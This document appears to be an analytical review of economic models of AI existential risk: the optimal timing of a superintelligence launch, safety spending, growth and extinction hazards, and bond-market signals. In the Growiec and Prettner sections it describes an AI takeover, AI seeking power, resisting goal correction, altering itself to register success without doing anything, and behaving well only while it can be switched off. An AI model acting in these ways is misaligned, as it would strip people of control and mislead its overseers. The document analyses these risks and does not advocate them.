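| Fall in risk per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
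| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more lives, on average, than are lost during the delay. If the extinction risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year of work removes about 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, before a launch they had an 80% chance of surviving, which lowers their chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and loss are nearly equal, so the best delay is short. At this rate of progress, society would launch at a risk of nearly 19%, even if the risk had started at 80%.

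Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for another year, and then slowly. The best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is four to nine months, depending on how fast safety improves before the system arrives.

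The advice to hurry depends on these assumed rates of progress. If researchers learned little from having the finished system, there would be less reason to rush towards it. A pause is useful only if competitors pause too.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. It could push development into secret or military projects. Chips could also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. These are serious practical problems, but they apply to the brief pause he favours as well as to a long one.

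Houlden added a pause to Jones's model. A six-month pause that cut the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% usually lowered welfare, because it delayed the benefits of growth. It helped only if utility was close to logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the hazard to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by about 3%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had made some answers wrong, and that with the error corrected, pauses are worthwhile in some additional cases.

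### Whether future people count

The strongest objection to Bostrom's calculation is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, including happiness for their children and for the world not to end.

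Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view. He adds that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. Another commenter cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. This is some evidence that people care less about distant generations than philosophers do, but it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to having no descendants at all, which is what the calculation requires.

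Jones's model includes future people, and giving them more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the sum of the discount rate and the death rate approaches zero, because society would be risking an endless future. If AI makes consumption infinite and also halves the death rate, a much lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk to over 90%.

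The 90% comes largely from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and each additional person adds to total welfare. In another example, he fixes the number of births and doesn't discount the future. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Even 50% is hard to accept as advice, because these examples assume that the only alternative is to go without the longer lives forever. A society that cared equally about all future generations could wait a century for safer AI or better medicine and lose only a tiny part of its future. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Jones also says that delaying AI until its risks are lower may be best, and that his calculations apply once further delay no longer helps.

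Both authors also treat extinction as a large number of individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and their view would justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

### Who takes the risk for everyone else

Jones and Bostrom calculate what would be best for a whole population, but its members would disagree. With a risk aversion of 2, a 1% hazard and 10% growth for everyone, someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average would never start it, because their life is already worth too much to them. Age and health matter too, since the old and the sick have less time to wait for a cure.

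In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If developers have logarithmic utility and the public has a risk aversion of 2, then at a 1% hazard the public would prefer to run AI for 4.5 years and developers for 40. Compared with never running AI, the public's choice would raise its expected welfare by only 1.4%, while the developers' choice would lower the public's expected welfare by 22%.

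Wealth should make developers more careful, though. Even with logarithmic utility, anyone who already consumes more than about 55 times the average would never start an AI with a 1% hazard. A billionaire who wants to start it anyway probably has a reason other than ordinary consumption, which could be fame, power, the hope of a much longer life or a belief that the risk is small.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques could therefore sometimes fail to reduce the overall risk, because they might persuade a selfish developer to launch sooner.

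The mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom answers a similar objection on the forum by saying that a patient can decide about surgery and still want someone to work out the odds. That is reasonable, but a patient can refuse the operation, whereas people who object to superintelligence would bear the risk anyway.

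### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI is coming and asks how much reducing its existential risk is worth. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

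In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then either die or survive. The risk at the end is

$$\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{n}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and $n$ is total spending in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP removes a fraction $\xi$ of the removable risk. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk and sets both fractions at one half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

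| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

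These figures look much too high for the risks he assumes. The March 2025 draft seems to count the safety benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. By its own estimate, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP to people alive today. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk.

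If the calculation includes all ten years of costs, the first dollar spent on a 1% risk brings a benefit of about 42 cents, so people who cared only about themselves would spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile for them when the risk is above about 2.4%. They would ideally spend 8.3% of GDP on a 5% risk and 15.8% on a 10% risk. People who also valued one future generation would spend about 2.7% of GDP on a 1% risk.

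Large spending is therefore still justified if the surveyed AI researchers are right about the danger, but not if the risk is 1%, as Jones more cautiously assumes. The abstract of the published book chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

How well the spending would work is even harder to estimate than the risk. Nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, or whether there are enough researchers to use it well. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount was. He is more confident that AI companies will spend too little on their own, because most of the people they put at risk are outside the company. As one remedy, he suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would pay for safety research.

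## Extinction risk that rises or falls with growth

Jones treats the hazard from AI as fixed, but it may depend on how fast the economy grows, how rich people are and who makes the decisions. Economists who include these links reach conflicting conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) concludes that humanity should not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend adopting a new technology slowly while people are still learning about its harms.

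### Why explosive growth might require an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner divide production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes both human thinking and computer programs. Hardware and software are complements, so robots are useless without instructions. If computers can supply all the instructions, the economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers, which they put at 20–30% a year. If some essential thinking still needs people, growth stays near its historical rate.

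If people keep deciding what to build, whom to lend to and when to go to war, those decisions become the bottleneck once machines do all other work. Growiec and Prettner therefore argue that a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. This could happen without violence, since a company that waits for human approval may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Growiec and Prettner also expect advanced AI to seek power without being told to, because resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal.

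This argument seems too strong. A shareholders' meeting takes about as long for a company worth a trillion dollars as for one worth a million, so people could keep the final say over a rapidly growing economy if each decision covered more output over time. Requiring human approval would slow some things down, and competition would push people to give it up. These are reasons to expect a gradual loss of control, but they don't prove that fast growth requires it.

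### The probability tree

Growiec and Prettner split the risk into four probabilities:

- $p_1$, that somebody builds transformative AI
- $p_2$, that it takes over, if somebody builds it
- $p_3$, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the outset, if it takes over
- $p_4$, that an AI with good goals at first fails later because nobody can correct it

The total risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

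$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Suppose the four probabilities are 80%, 50%, 20% and 25%:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds transformative AI | 1 − 0.8 | 20% |
| People build it and stay in control | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| AI takes over and serves people well | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 24% |
| AI takes over with bad goals | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 8% |
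| AI takes over with good goals but fails later | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 | 8% |

The total risk is 16%, but it is 40% if a takeover happens. Someone deciding whether to hand over control should use the 40%.

The total is also a poor guide to the chance of a boom. Growiec and Prettner list several sets of probabilities with similar totals. If every step has a 50% chance, the risk is 19% and the chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6%. If someone is certain to build the AI, a takeover is 80% likely and each kind of failure has a 10% chance, the risk is 15% and the chance of a good takeover is 65%.

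### Five ways a takeover could fail

1. The AI doesn't care about people at all, and uses the energy and materials they need for something else.
2. Its idea of human welfare is too narrow. It might provide food and housing, for example, but ignore the air people breathe.
3. Its idea of human welfare is too broad, so it spends resources on things that do people no good.
4. Economic growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution, deadlier weapons or a loss of purpose in people's lives, and the AI doesn't correct its course.
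5. The AI stops working. For example, it might alter itself to register success without doing anything, leaving people dependent on machines they can't operate.

The last two can happen long after a successful takeover. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct its goals. Growiec and Prettner expect AI to resist such corrections by default, because changing its goals would interfere with achieving its current ones.

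Even an AI that wants to maximise human welfare needs a definition of welfare. If it maximises total welfare, it might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximises average welfare, it might keep the population small, by birth control or killing people. Economists can leave this choice open when they advise a government that voters can remove, but people couldn't replace an AI that had chosen badly.

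### How much risk to accept

Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants to maximise human welfare and chooses between a takeover with 30% growth and a world without one, where growth is 1.75%. They discount the future by 3% a year and use a risk aversion of 1.5. With these values, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain to follow eventually, it has to be at least 196 years away. (One passage of the paper gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but its own tables and conclusions show 0.28%.)

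The highest acceptable extinction risk is extremely sensitive to risk aversion. In February 2026 slides for a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) used a risk aversion of 2, and the highest acceptable risk was one in 100,000. The April revision of the paper lowered risk aversion to 1.5, which made the acceptable risk about 240 times as high. With logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, it is 45%.

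Most of this sensitivity comes from an unusual assumption about the value of life. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be barely worth living. Growiec and Prettner presumably measured consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The implied value of a life is nearly $700 million, compared with Jones's $10 million.

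The table recalculates the acceptable risk with Jones's value of six, keeping everything else the same:

| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in their model | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The advice to avoid AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore doesn't hold under a more ordinary value of life. But a 16% limit is still strict compared with many estimates of the danger. In the illustrative tree, a takeover brings a 20% chance of immediate extinction and another 20% chance of extinction later. If the later failures come after 50 years, a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would still refuse, while one with logarithmic utility would accept. The limit also depends on how fast the economy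 could grow with people still in control. If that growth were 5% instead of 1.75%, the limit would fall from 16% to 10%.

### Risk that builds up after the takeover

Growiec and Prettner also let the hazard rise as consumption grows, because an AI with fixed goals might ignore the side effects of growth. In one version, the yearly hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Exponential growth then raises the hazard by the same amount every year, which makes eventual extinction certain. They report that with a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would never build such an AI.

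"Never" is slightly too strong, because their numerical method couldn't detect very small risks. Their equations imply that the planner would accept a hazard that rises forever if it started below about 0.004% a year. If the hazard levels off instead, the planner would accept a ceiling of up to about 0.009% a year. Both limits would be higher with a more typical value of life.

If nobody can stop AI development, the remaining question is how much to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner answer it with logarithmic utility, because with higher risk aversion the planner would give up nearly everything:

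| Risk that the payment eliminates | Share of consumption the planner would give up every year |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance after 50 years | 25% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then 10% chance after 50 years | 94% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

A permanent 87.5% cut in consumption is bearable in this scenario because consumption grows by 30% a year, so people would be as rich as they were before the cut in about seven years. The value placed on life also matters less here, since with Jones's value the planner would still give up 80% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk.

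Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate of about $50 million in 2020. That figure is old, but spending can't plausibly have risen to anywhere near a tenth of world consumption. The size of the gap depends on the risk. They link the row with two 1% risks to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, but those risks apply only after a takeover, and LeCun puts the total below 0.01%. Eliminating a 0.01% risk would still be worth about 0.2% of consumption a year, or more than $100 billion worldwide. These amounts are the value of complete safety, which spending may not be able to achieve.

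### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, a world without AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume instead that existing technology, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, already creates some chance of extinction every year. If technology stopped advancing, that risk would persist and humanity would eventually go extinct. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving for 10,000.

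The chance of surviving forever is

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the hazard in year $t$. It is above zero only if all the yearly hazards add up to a finite total, so the hazard has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall fast enough.

Suppose the annual risk of extinction depends only on the level of technology, and humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which that risk is 0.5%. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 39%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 22%. People might see the annual risk rise sooner and conclude that faster progress had made them less safe, even though the total risk had fallen. If the dangerous stage never ends, extinction is certain at either speed.

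So far, nothing guarantees that better technology eventually becomes safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect it. Technology $A$ sets the most that people could consume, and they choose to consume a fraction $x$ of it. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as profitable but dangerous activities that people give up. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

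where $\bar\delta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Better technology always raises the hazard if people don't respond, and safety measures lower it.

A planner weighs one more unit of consumption against the danger it creates. If $V$ is the value of humanity's whole future, the best hazard once safety spending has begun is

$$\delta = \frac{c\,u'(c)}{\beta V}$$

The best hazard is one divided by the product of $\beta$ and the value of the future, measured in years of current consumption. For example, if $\beta$ is 2 and the future is worth 250 years of consumption, the best hazard is 0.2% a year.

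At first, people are too poor to spend anything on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As in Jones's model, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if risk aversion is above 1 and safety measures are effective enough ($\beta$ greater than $\alpha$). With logarithmic utility, the hazard still falls, but only roughly in inverse proportion to time. Its sum over all future years is infinite, so extinction is eventually certain.

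The safety measures this requires are enormous. With a risk aversion of 2, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, a thousandfold improvement in technology raises consumption only tenfold, because people give up 99% of what they could consume. The hazard falls to a tenth of its peak. If technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard peaks at 0.1%, the total risk from the peak onwards is about 14%. If technology grows by 4% a year, the hazard falls twice as fast and the total risk is about 7%. (This treats the value of the future as constant. If people expect faster growth, they also have more to lose and become more careful straight away.)

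### When faster growth doesn't help

The fall in risk depends on a planner who can choose safety for the whole world. In a forum discussion of an early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, commenters endorse an objection by the researcher Carl Shulman that rivalry matters more than wealth. A country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich its people are. This is a serious objection because AI companies and governments that fear falling behind are in a similar position, and wealth would make people want more safety without helping them agree on it.

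Extinction can also be unavoidable for technical reasons. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, this happens if a larger economy raises the risk too much and safety research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

Another problem arises if only the dangerous technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology grows as a power of time and safety improves on a fixed schedule:

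$$\delta_t = (1+t)^{k}\times(1+t)^{-2}$$

With $k = 0.5$, the hazards add up to 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving, but with $k = 1.5$ they add up to infinity and the chance is zero. This could easily apply to AI, since better chips don't automatically speed up treaties or the training of inspectors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years of safety technology advancing ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable.

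Ordinary growth also offers little protection against a danger that arrives within a decade, because it raises incomes too slowly. After ten years, people whose incomes grow by 4% a year are only about 22% richer than people whose incomes grow by 2%, which would hardly change how much they were willing to pay for safety.

### Risk from the speed of development

Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose each new invention has a fixed chance of killing everyone the first time somebody tries it. Making the same inventions sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the dangerous ones would eliminate it. Faster progress does raise the total risk if haste makes each experiment more dangerous, for example by leaving developers less time for tests.

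In the example below, existing technology poses an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The speed of technological growth adds 0.01 percentage points to this when technology grows by 2% a year, and the added risk rises with the square of the growth rate. The last column gives the total risk over the time technology takes to improve 100-fold.

| Growth of technology per year | Years needed | Yearly hazard | Total risk |
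|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 461 | 0.10% | 38% |
| 2% | 230 | 0.11% | 22% |
| 6% | 77 | 0.19% | 14% |
| 20% | 23 | 1.10% | 22% |
| 30% | 15 | 2.35% | 30% |

The safest growth rate is about 6%, three times the starting rate. Growth of 20% a year is as dangerous overall as growth of 2%, and explosive growth of 30% is more dangerous than either. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster progress brings both more consumption and less risk until growth reaches that rate, after which people have to choose between the two. Nobody has measured how the hazard depends on speed, so we can't tell from their result whether an AI boom would push growth past that rate.

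### Adopting slowly while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, industries that have already adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger over time, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first, then faster as they become more confident that the technology is safe.

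Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 30% chance each year of causing a visible disaster. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 4%, and after ten years to 0.7%. Industries where a failure would do little harm can adopt it early, while hospitals or power grids wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that it can be optimal to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the damage it could do grows with its productivity. Adopting a year earlier adds one year of benefits but risks permanent damage. With a discount rate of 5%, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of 33 if it grows by 2% a year, and 100 if it grows by 4%. A year's benefit of 1 unit would justify a 3% chance of the damage at 2% growth, but only a 1% chance at 4%.

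Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every industry would help but usually wouldn't be enough, because industries differ in how much harm they could do.

This reasoning works best for harms that leave survivors, such as cyberattacks or financial crashes, because nobody can learn from an extinction. An AI that behaved well while people could switch it off might also act differently later, which would make years without a disaster weaker evidence of safety than in the example.

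### Speeding up or slowing down

| Model | Advice | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Don't build transformative AI unless the risk is very low | The world is safe without it, and a year of life is worth hundreds of years of consumption |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Usually speed up technology in general | The world is already dangerous, and richer people will buy safety together |
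| Acemoglu and Lensman | Start slowly and speed up later | Time reveals the harms, and people can't easily undo early mistakes |

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result covers technology as a whole, including vaccines and other protective inventions, while Growiec and Prettner consider a single technology. So someone could consistently want faster progress in medicine and a slower, more careful introduction of AI.

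The main disagreement is over what would happen without AI. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for about 10 percentage points. That leaves a little under 0.1% a year for other causes. If a well-behaved AI eliminated a hazard of 0.1% a year, the highest extinction risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept would rise from 0.28% to 3.5%. With Jones's value of life, it would rise only from 16% to 19%. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could also make the other dangers worse, for example by designing deadly pathogens, which would lower the acceptable risk.

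## What interest rates and share prices say about growth and extinction

People who buy thirty-year bonds have money at stake on how rich they will be in thirty years and whether anyone will be alive to collect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that bond prices can therefore help to forecast transformative AI. If investors expected either explosive growth or extinction, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be very high. (Halperin later co-wrote the model in which automated AI research makes growth explode.)

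### Why a boom and extinction both raise interest rates

People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead, or if they expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. In both cases they would rather spend now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

Suppose a person saves one unit of consumption for a year at a real rate $r$. With the usual utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth $c^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is risk aversion. If consumption grows at rate $g$, an extra unit is worth $e^{-\gamma g}$ times as much next year as it is today. Impatience $\rho$ reduces this by a factor of $e^{-\rho}$, and the person survives to enjoy it with probability $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the extinction hazard. Saving a little more is neither better nor worse than spending if

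$$e^{r}\,e^{-\rho}\,e^{-h}\,e^{-\gamma g} = 1$$

which means that

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g$$

The real rate equals impatience, plus the extinction hazard, plus risk aversion times growth. With impatience of 1% a year, the rule gives these rates:

| Expected growth | Yearly extinction hazard | Real rate, log utility | Real rate, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
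| 15% | 0 | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 0 | 31% | 61% |

An interest rate alone doesn't show whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. With log utility and a 1% rate of pure time preference, a 4% interest rate could reflect 3% growth and no extinction risk, or 2% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction.

Chow and colleagues show that the rule holds in several kinds of model, including ones where people can't borrow freely. Expected growth would not raise rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if new products kept extra consumption as valuable as it was before. Expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

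### The evidence from 89 countries

To test the part of the rule about growth, Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters, who predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries. In countries whose governments issue inflation-linked bonds, each additional percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 point and averaged about 0.5.

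The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but smaller. With log utility, a percentage point of growth should add a full point to the real rate, and with higher risk aversion it should add more. Errors in measuring expectations would make the estimates too low, which may explain part of the gap. Expected growth also accounts for no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. The forecasters' expectations changed only modestly, so applying this evidence to a jump in growth from 2% to 15% requires a large extrapolation.

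The evidence on how life expectancy affects saving and education comes from individuals. Savings rose in Malawi when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues also cite a study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s in which people saved less where more of them feared nuclear war, but with so few countries the result is only suggestive.

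### What low yields can rule out

Chow and colleagues first made their argument in January 2023. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

One of their own examples shows how much else affects these rates. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. With log utility and impatience of 1%, the rule implies that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for half a century, which nobody did. The rate was probably so low because British pension funds need such bonds to match the pensions they have promised, and will pay a lot for them.

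Real rates then rose quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022. The American ten-year real rate rose from below −1% in March of that year to about 1.6% at the end of it, mainly because the Federal Reserve was trying to bring down inflation.

The rise of about one percentage point in long-term rates during 2026 isn't adjusted for inflation, so real rates may have risen less. AI companies' borrowing can push rates up, but so can government deficits and worries about inflation. Companies that borrow to build data centres expect to profit from AI, but that doesn't mean their lenders expect to be much richer. Rates also remain far below the 16% that the rule gives for 15% growth. In March, in the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's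 hopes for growth hadn't shown up in interest rates.

Low rates are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because investors may think a boom is possible without being sure of it. Suppose growth will be 2% a year for ten years, and there is then a chance $p$ that it jumps to 15% for the next twenty. With log utility and impatience of 1%, a bond that pays one unit after thirty years costs

$$P = (1-p)\,e^{-0.9} + p\,e^{-3.5}$$

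The 0.9 comes from thirty years at 3%, and the 3.5 from ten years at 3% plus twenty years at 16%. The yield is $-\ln(P)/30$. The second column of the table shows this yield, and the third shows what it would be if, instead of the boom, extinction came at some point before the bond matures.

| Chance of the event | 30-year real yield, boom | 30-year real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
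| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% | nobody would lend |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to the bond's interest rate. The bond would be worth very little to its owner in the boom, but it keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases, so its price falls by less than a tenth. A 50% chance adds only about two points, less than the American ten-year rate rose during 2022. Higher risk aversion hardly changes these figures, because the bond is already nearly worthless to its owner in the boom.

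So low yields are good evidence that investors aren't close to certain of a growth explosion within a decade or so, but they don't rule out that investors see a 10% or even a 25% chance of one. The same goes for extinction. If bond buyers agreed with the median AI researcher in the survey that Jones cites, who puts the existential risk at 5% or 10%, this would add less than 0.4 percentage points to a thirty-year yield, which is too little to distinguish from everything else that moves the bond market.

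### Bond yields around the release of new models

Changes in bond yields around AI news may be more informative than the level of yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measure how yields on American government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-linked (TIPS), changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and repeat this with 30 days on each side.

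Yields fell after new models were released, whereas Chow and colleagues' rule implies that they should rise if a new model is good news about growth. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and it lasted about six weeks. Yields also fell in the first version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases. After correcting for the many maturities tested, they found that random dates produced moves at least as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

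The result is stronger for releases that seemed to bring good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of 13. The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the 17. Random dates showed as large a fall less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields didn't move significantly around the other 13 releases.

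If investors dislike fast AI progress, or save more because of it, slow progress should have raised yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slow" releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly on average even around those 13 dates.

There are some reasons for caution:

- Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, or about one every three weeks. The longer window covers about twelve weeks, so most days that year belong to several windows at once. The study separates the effects with a regression, but this works properly only if every release has a similar effect.
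- Other news could have moved yields. Silicon Valley Bank failed four days before GPT-4 came out, for example. The estimates stay similar without any single release, though dropping certain sets of two or three makes them statistically insignificant.
- If 30 releases had each lowered yields by 0.1 points for good, the total would be 3 points. Long-term American yields were actually higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT came out. Either the effect faded or other forces more than cancelled it.

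Andrews and Farboodi also calculate what investors would have to believe if the simple rule were correct. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of annual growth or 2.9 points of the yearly chance of an extreme event.

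Neither total is believable. Investors would have had to stop expecting most of the growth that a rich country normally has, during a boom in AI shares, or they would have had to start with a hazard of at least 2.9% a year, which is a 58% chance of an extreme event within thirty years. A falling hazard can't be the full explanation anyway, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, and their relative prices changed. The simple rule therefore seems incomplete.

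### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One possibility is that AI makes American government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

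Interest rates could also be low because the gains from AI go to rich people, who save more of their income. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an AI boom enriches such households, and their extra savings push interest rates down. People in general could then still expect to be better off, even with low rates.

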